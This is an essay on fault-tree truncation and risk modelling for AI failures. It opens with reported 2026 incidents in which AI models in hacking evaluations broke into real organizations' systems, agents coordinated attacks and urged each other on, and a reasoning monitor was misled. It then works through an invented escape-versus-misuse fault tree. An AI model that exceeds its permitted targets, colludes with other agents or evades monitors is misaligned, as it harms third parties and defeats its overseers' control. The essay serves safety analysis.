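AI companies test their models' hacking skills in exercises where a model must find hidden data on a simulated network. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped such an exercise and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

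In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The same outside partner had built the exercises in all four cases, and several conditions coincided:

- A misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet, although the prompt told the model that it had no access.
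- The prompt did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.
- Anthropic had deliberately left off the safeguards that it applies to its public models.
- Nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to stop them.
- The model discounted signs that its surroundings were real, or recognized a real target and continued anyway.

The OpenAI incident was much larger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated it for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they shared a software service that did not keep its users apart. The counts are approximate because the three investigators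 had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the evaluation ran with reduced safeguards and without the company's usual monitoring of models' written reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet, and that after another alert on June 27, on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

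### Were the conditions independent?

Many of these conditions had the same cause. The runs were tests of hacking ability, so the models had instructions to attack something and the companies had removed safeguards. Suppose 1% of a company's runs are such tests, and that those runs, and no others, have an offensive task, no safeguards and weak monitoring. A modeler who gives each condition a probability of 1% and multiplies the probabilities gets one in a million, but the three conditions occur together in 1% of runs, which is 10,000 times as often.

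The model's errors also depended on the setup. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the system as real for only about 1% of its actions. A test of whether the model can recognize a real system would therefore have greatly underestimated how often it failed to act on the evidence in that run.

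The same faulty reasoning could defeat a second barrier. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A fault tree with separate events for "model misjudges its surroundings" and "monitor misses the attack" would need to account for the dependence between them. The filters that Anthropic uses on one of its public models did not share this weakness and would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined in depth.

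An incident rate can be just as misleading in a fault tree. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. If a modeler used this as the probability that a model attacks a real system and multiplied it by a one in 1,000 chance of a misconfigured environment, the result would be 4 × 10⁻⁸. But the rate already reflects how rarely environments were misconfigured, so the calculation counts the misconfiguration twice. The correct input is the probability of an attack given the misconfiguration. When Anthropic simulated a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Using 0.8 gives 8 × 10⁻⁴ for exercises of that kind, nearly 20,000 times the first result. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and Anthropic is cautious about how well simulations predict real-world behavior.

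OpenAI's figures show a similar dependence. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. The agents also influenced each other. One hesitated to act against an outside company, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. If the 700 attackers' decisions were treated as independent, the event would look practically impossible.

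Some of the conditions may have coincided by chance. In one of Anthropic's incidents, for example, the fictional target had the same name as a real company with a website. A misconfigured connection was also not a necessary condition. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. A fault tree would therefore need an OR gate above "misconfigured connection" and "intended connection".

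### Judging probabilities after the event

No published fault tree preceded the AI incidents, so nobody can say that a cutoff removed them. They most resemble combinations that were never modeled. Anthropic says it had never tested a model in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. By September it had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness in the models also contributed, so a fault tree drawn in July might have omitted those causes.

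In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR was more confident in this because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version had broken into real systems during testing in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The break-in was not a catastrophe and did not happen in public use, so it does not refute METR's judgment, but it shows that the absence of known incidents depends partly on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

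Investigators also study incidents because they happened, which makes their probabilities hard to judge. Suppose a risk model correctly gives each of 10,000 combinations of faults a frequency of one in a million per year. Over 1,000 years of combined plant operation, about ten of them should occur. Each would look like an error in the model to an investigator who considered it alone. To measure how often low estimates are wrong, analysts would have to record the estimates in advance, including those for combinations they discarded, and then count how many combinations occurred.

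## A worked AI fault tree with guessed probabilities

There is no fault tree for the 2026 AI incidents, so this section uses an invented one to show how a cutoff can affect an analysis of AI failures. The tree below has six basic events, and all its probabilities are made up.

### Two routes to the same harm

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that writes code and uses the internet. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep it away from real systems. The top event is that the agent causes serious damage in a given month. An OR gate joins two routes to it, and each route is an AND gate over three events:

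- Misuse: someone makes a harmful request (0.5), the filter misses it (0.02) and the model complies (0.05).
- Escape: the agent acts outside its task (0.01), the sandbox is misconfigured (0.01) and the monitor misses the activity (0.01).

Each route is one minimal cut set. Misuse has a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, and escape has a probability of 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is 5.01 × 10⁻⁴. The cut sets share no events, so the min-cut upper bound is exact and overcounting does not affect the analysis that follows.

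The company could base the misuse figures on data by counting harmful requests and testing the filter on thousands of them. It would have much less evidence about escape, and people write numbers like 0.01 when they mean "unlikely".

The analyst chooses a cutoff of 10⁻⁵. The escape cut set is ten times too small, so the solver drops it. The decade test gives no warning:

| Cutoff | Cut sets kept | Total | Change |
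|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 5.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% |

An analyst using the 5% criterion would stop at a cutoff of 10⁻⁵. One who lowered the cutoff another step to be safe would see a change of 0.2% and conclude that 10⁻⁵ had been low enough.

The importance measures from the two versions are:

| Event | FV, full tree | FV, saved list | RAW, full tree | RAW, saved list |
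|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.998 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Filter misses it | 0.998 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Model complies | 0.998 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Agent acts outside its task | 0.002 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Sandbox misconfigured | 0.002 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Monitor misses the activity | 0.002 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

Truncation only partly explains the low scores in the last three rows. Even in the full tree, these events fall below the NRC's significance thresholds, an FV of 0.005 and a RAW of 2. RAW treats only one event as certain at a time, and the product of the other two guessed probabilities is still 10⁻⁴. If two of the three events are certain, the total rises about 21-fold, and if all three are, the damage is certain too. An analyst needs the full tree to calculate this.

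### Correcting the guesses afterward

Now suppose the company learns that its three guesses about escape were too low. The table shows the effect of multiplying each of them by the same factor:

| Each guess multiplied by | Escape cut set | Total, full tree | Total, saved list | Escape's share of the true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.08 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6% |
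| 5 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 1.50 × 10⁻³ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 67% |

If the guesses about escape are each ten times too low, escape accounts for two thirds of the risk and the true total is three times the original figure. Correcting the guesses doesn't change the total calculated from the saved list, because the list no longer contains the three events. An analyst who ran this sensitivity study on the saved list would wrongly report that the risk doesn't depend on the guesses about escape.

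The error also affects what the company fixes. According to the saved list, halving the filter's miss rate would halve the risk, and improving the monitor would not reduce it at all. In the corrected tree, halving the monitor's miss rate lowers the total risk by a third, while halving the filter's lowers it by only a sixth.

Solving the tree again with the new numbers would fix this, since 10⁻³ is a hundred times the cutoff. An article in Nuclear Engineering International similarly recommends against using a saved list in risk monitors, programs that recalculate a plant's risk as its condition changes, because the baseline scenarios would be incomplete once, say, the plant's operating mode changed. The RiskWatcher program instead converts the whole PRA model into a form it can solve quickly.

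*Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (Rauzy, 2018) provides good evidence on the other side. Rauzy doubled the probability of every basic event in three large nuclear models, and the totals rose by factors of about 10, 26 and 17. Most of the increase came from the higher probabilities, and much less came from cut sets that newly passed the cutoff. Rauzy concluded that analysts can probably reuse one list of cut sets for uncertainty calculations. They usually do this because solving the model again for every random draw would take too long.

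The AI tree passes Rauzy's test as well. Both cut sets have three events, so doubling all six probabilities multiplies each cut set's probability by eight, to 4 × 10⁻³ for misuse and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for escape. Their ratio stays the same, so the saved list's total is still only 0.2% too low. The saved list fails when the errors are concentrated in the events that truncation removed. That is unlikely if all the probabilities come from similar failure records, but much more likely if the company has measured one route and guessed the other.

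Rauzy also suggests studying the probabilities of the few most important events when the inputs are so uncertain that the total loses its meaning. For the AI tree, an analyst who picked those events from the saved list would study the request, the filter and the model's compliance, but not the three worst guesses.

### Giving each guess a range

An analyst might try to deal with the problem by admitting how uncertain the guesses are. Suppose each of the three escape events has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.01 and a 95th percentile of 0.1. The misuse probabilities stay fixed. The average probability of the escape cut set then follows in a few steps:

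1. The 95th percentile of a lognormal lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation σ is therefore ln(0.1/0.01)/1.645, or 1.40.
2. The average of one guess is 0.01 × exp(σ²/2), or 0.0266.
3. If the errors in the three guesses are independent, the average of the product is 0.0266³, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.
4. If the errors are fully shared, all three events have the same unknown probability X, and the average of X³ is 0.01³ × exp(9σ²/2), or about 6.8 × 10⁻³.
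5. A lognormal has no upper limit, so X exceeds 1 about once in 2,000 draws, which is impossible for a probability. Counting those draws as 1 lowers the average to about 1.7 × 10⁻³.

The cap hardly matters when the errors are independent, where it lowers the average from 1.9 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The two cases compare as follows:

| Escape cut set | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
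| Median | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Average | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 95th percentile | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Chance that it exceeds the cutoff | 17% | 29% |
| Chance that it exceeds misuse | 0.5% | 7% |
| Share of the average total | 4% | 78% |

Both averages are above the cutoff, although the median is only a tenth of it. An analyst who had entered the average of each range, 0.0266, instead of the median would have barely kept the cut set. Using averages is normal nuclear practice. Deng quotes the NRC's guide RG 1.174, which calls for mean values in the initial comparison of PRA results with its acceptance guidelines. But an AI expert's best guess is often well below the average.

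If the analyst enters the ranges only after truncation, they make no difference, and every draw returns 5 × 10⁻⁴.

The figure of 1.7 × 10⁻³ is somewhat suspect. It is higher than the cut set's 95th percentile, and about 88% of it comes from the highest 1% of draws, in which each of the three events has a probability above 0.26. A distribution with a thinner tail would give a much lower average. Fully shared errors are also an extreme assumption, although one cause did defeat several safeguards at once in the 2026 incidents. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that the average could be anywhere from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻³, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured.

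The average of such a lopsided distribution is also hard to estimate by simulation. Deng calculates that a single lognormal quantity this wide needs about 170,000 draws to give a 90% confidence interval no wider than 2% of the average. By the same formula, the escape cut set with shared errors needs about 7.6 million draws. With the 25,000 draws that Deng says EPRI recommends, the average would be uncertain by about 17% in either direction, which is accurate enough to show that escape matters.

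Importance measures change too. Borgonovo and Smith (2012) point out in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* that analysts traditionally calculate RAW from point estimates, although uncertainty in the inputs can reorder the ranking and change the expected risk. With fully shared errors, the filter's RAW in the AI tree falls from 50 to 12, because the average total is more than four times as high. Each escape event's RAW rises from 1.2 to 2.0, at the NRC's threshold, and its FV from 0.002 to 0.78.

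### Trying the remedies

The method that nuclear analysts use for operator errors works on this tree. The analyst first sets the probabilities of the three guessed events to 1, so the product for escape is 1 and the solver keeps that cut set. The analyst then restores the guesses of 0.01. Because the saved list contains both cut sets, every later correction works, including the tenfold one.

The nuclear procedure ends by applying the cutoff again to the corrected cut sets, which would remove escape a second time. For AI events, the analyst would have to skip that step and accept a list with entries below the cutoff. The analyst must also enter 1 as a number rather than fix the events as logically true. If all three were fixed as true, damage would be certain, and the solver would simplify the whole tree to "true" and report no cut sets.

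Another option is to apply the cutoff to upper credible values, here the 95th percentiles, which are all 0.1. Their product is 10⁻³, so the solver keeps the escape cut set. The analyst then restores the central guesses. This keeps fewer cut sets than setting every guess to 1, which matters in a big model, but it works only if the ranges are wide enough. If an overconfident expert put each upper value at 0.02, the product would be 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the solver would drop the cut set.

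Duflot and colleagues propose a rule that also keeps the escape cut set. The rule gives the least likely event in each cut set a probability of 1 before comparing the product with the threshold. For escape, the product becomes 10⁻⁴, well above a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁶ (1% of the total).

A stricter test makes no assumption about how the events depend on each other. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) warns that standard techniques, which assume independence, can severely underestimate risk when an agent uses several tools in a row. It instead calculates a bound over the possible joint probabilities. For three events with probabilities of 0.01, the highest possible joint probability is 0.01, if they always happen together, which is 10,000 times the product of their probabilities. An analyst who compared this bound with the cutoff would truncate very little,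 keeping escape and every other cut set in which no single event falls below the cutoff.

All these methods look adequate on a tree with one escape cut set. They do less well when someone adds detail. Suppose the analyst replaces each of the three escape events with 20 separate causes, each with a probability of 0.0005. There are now 8,000 escape cut sets with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, and they still add up to about 10⁻⁶. The table shows the value that each method compares with its threshold:

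| What the solver tests | One escape cut set | Result | Each of 8,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central guesses | 10⁻⁶ | dropped | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | dropped |
| Averages of the ranges | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | kept | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | dropped |
| Upper credible values | 10⁻³ | kept | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | dropped |
| Least likely event set to 1 | 10⁻⁴ | kept | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | dropped |
| Highest possible joint probability | 0.01 | kept | 0.0005 | kept |
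| All guesses set to 1 | 1 | kept | 1 | kept |

If all 60 causes were ten times as likely as guessed, the escape route would have a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁴, and truncating with upper credible values would still have missed it. An analyst who uses that method should apply it to a coarse version of the tree, or lower the cutoff as the model grows. Setting the guesses to 1 avoids the problem but adds 8,000 cut sets to the list.

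The company could also keep its ordinary cutoff and publish what the solver discarded. Rauzy notes that a solver can track what it discards and calculate an upper bound on the true probability. For the simple tree, the record would be one line that names the three escape events and gives a bound of 10⁻⁶. The names matter more than the bound, because the bound is correct only if the guesses are. A reader who thinks 0.1 is more realistic for each event can cube it and see that the route needs attention. If the report said only "discarded remainder below 10⁻⁶", readers couldn't make this check and might be wrongly reassured.

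The record can be short, because a solver usually discards a whole branch or an unfinished combination, and one line can cover thousands of cut sets. In the detailed tree, the escape branch has no repeated events, so a program could calculate its exact probability from the bottom up in about 60 steps. Branches that share events with the rest of the tree are harder to calculate, and their bounds may be too loose to be useful.

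Finally, the analyst could use no cutoff at all, which takes almost no computation with six events. The NRC's *Fault Tree Quantification Results* solved fault trees for the reactor protection systems of Combustion Engineering plants without a truncation level, once assuming that the operator always fails to shut the reactor down manually and once giving that failure a probability of 0.01. Solving the full tree under both assumptions is probably the best approach available for a single system with one doubtful human action.

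### A tree this small needs no cutoff

Nobody would truncate a tree with two cut sets, and the published AI risk models described earlier don't use a cutoff either. The example shows how the error arises, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made it. The error is a danger when a model is too large to solve in full and when analysts choose what to model.

Rauzy's experiments show roughly how large a model can get before a cutoff becomes unavoidable. On an ordinary PC with 8 gigabytes of memory, the solver could store about 60 million cut sets. For one of the nuclear models, which has 1,733 basic events, the solver used a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ and found 17.6 million cut sets in under five minutes, but 218 of the events appeared in none of them. In another model, with 2,816 events, a cutoff of 10⁻¹² captured 99% of the total risk but only 46% of the events. An analyst could therefore have a well-converged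 risk total and still be unable to run a sensitivity study on more than half of the inputs.

An AI model could reach this size quickly if its builders listed every kind of harmful request, every tool an agent can use and every way a monitor can fail. Adding detail can then remove even well-measured risks from the total. Suppose the analyst splits "filter misses it" into ten kinds of miss with a probability of 0.002 each, and "model complies" into ten kinds of compliance at 0.005 each. Misuse becomes 100 cut sets of 5 × 10⁻⁶, all below the cutoff of 10⁻⁵. The solver reports a total risk of zero, although the system causes serious damage about once in 2,000 months. Rauzy calls this the model refinement paradox, because the estimated risk falls as the model becomes more detailed. A decade test would catch this case, because the total would jump at the next step.

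Murray and colleagues see another drawback to detailed trees. Experts who estimate the probability of a broad step, such as an attacker getting into a network, can allow for routes that nobody has listed. When modelers split the step into specific routes, they lose that allowance. This is a reason to keep AI trees small enough to solve without a cutoff, at least until data support the detail.

Even with a small tree, an analyst must select which routes to model. One with time for only one route would compare rough estimates of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for misuse and 10⁻⁶ for escape, and choose misuse. The guess then excludes escape just as a cutoff would, but at a stage where most of the remedies above can't help. If the tree has no escape branch, the analyst can't set the escape events to 1, or recover them by solving the tree without truncation.

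Some methods for AI agents start at this point. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates a risk score for one failure path at a time. The score is the product of five factors, including how often the threat occurs and how severe the result is, divided by the effectiveness of the controls. In the paper's warehouse robot example, the path runs from corrupted sensor data through delayed computation to unsafe movement. The method shows in detail how that path leads to harm, but a path that the analyst doesn't choose gets no score. Choosing the right paths is especially hard for language models because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, they can fail in ways that hide their errors.

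Publishing a record of discards is the only one of the remedies that can also be applied to selection. The modelers would list each scenario they rejected and the guesses that led them to reject it. For the AI tree, the record would be one line, "escape, three events at 0.01 each, not modeled". If a later test showed that agents leave their tasks once in ten attempts, someone could find the line and reconsider whether to model escape.

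### Too many combinations to read

But a team that keeps every combination anyone can imagine may lose the few that matter among thousands that don't. Murray and colleagues make this complaint about the PRA for AI framework, whose systematic search they call "potentially overwhelming". Rauzy's results support them. In the model with 1,733 events, three cut sets, built from four events, account for about three quarters of the total, so an engineer could usefully concentrate on those three.

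The cut-set list for the detailed AI tree has one entry for misuse and 8,000 for escape. At ten minutes per entry, a reviewer would need about eight months of full-time work to check the escape entries, which account for 0.2% of the risk under the central guesses.

But a combination can stay in the file without taking up anyone's time. All 8,000 entries combine an agent that leaves its task, a weak sandbox and a blind monitor, so software can show them as one line with a combined probability. Misuse still ranks first when the list is sorted by central guesses, but escape would rank first in a second list sorted by upper credible values, at 10⁻³ against 5 × 10⁻⁴ for misuse. When an entry moves that far between the two lists, a reviewer knows that its position depends on guesses.

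If the analyst gives every speculative event an upper value near 1, every combination rises to the top of the second list and its order means nothing. EPRI's suggestion for human errors also helps here. The analyst calculates how likely the guessed events would have to be for a combination to matter, then judges whether that is believable. Escape is as likely as misuse when each of its three events has a probability of about 0.08, eight times the guess. A combination of five guessed events would match misuse at about 0.22 each.

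This check assumes independence, so the reviewer must also check whether a single fault could cause all the events in the combination. A shared fault with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would make escape as likely as misuse, even if each of the three guesses of 0.01 were correct. A combination that fails both checks can go to the bottom of the file, but it should stay listed because the next test result may change one of the guesses.
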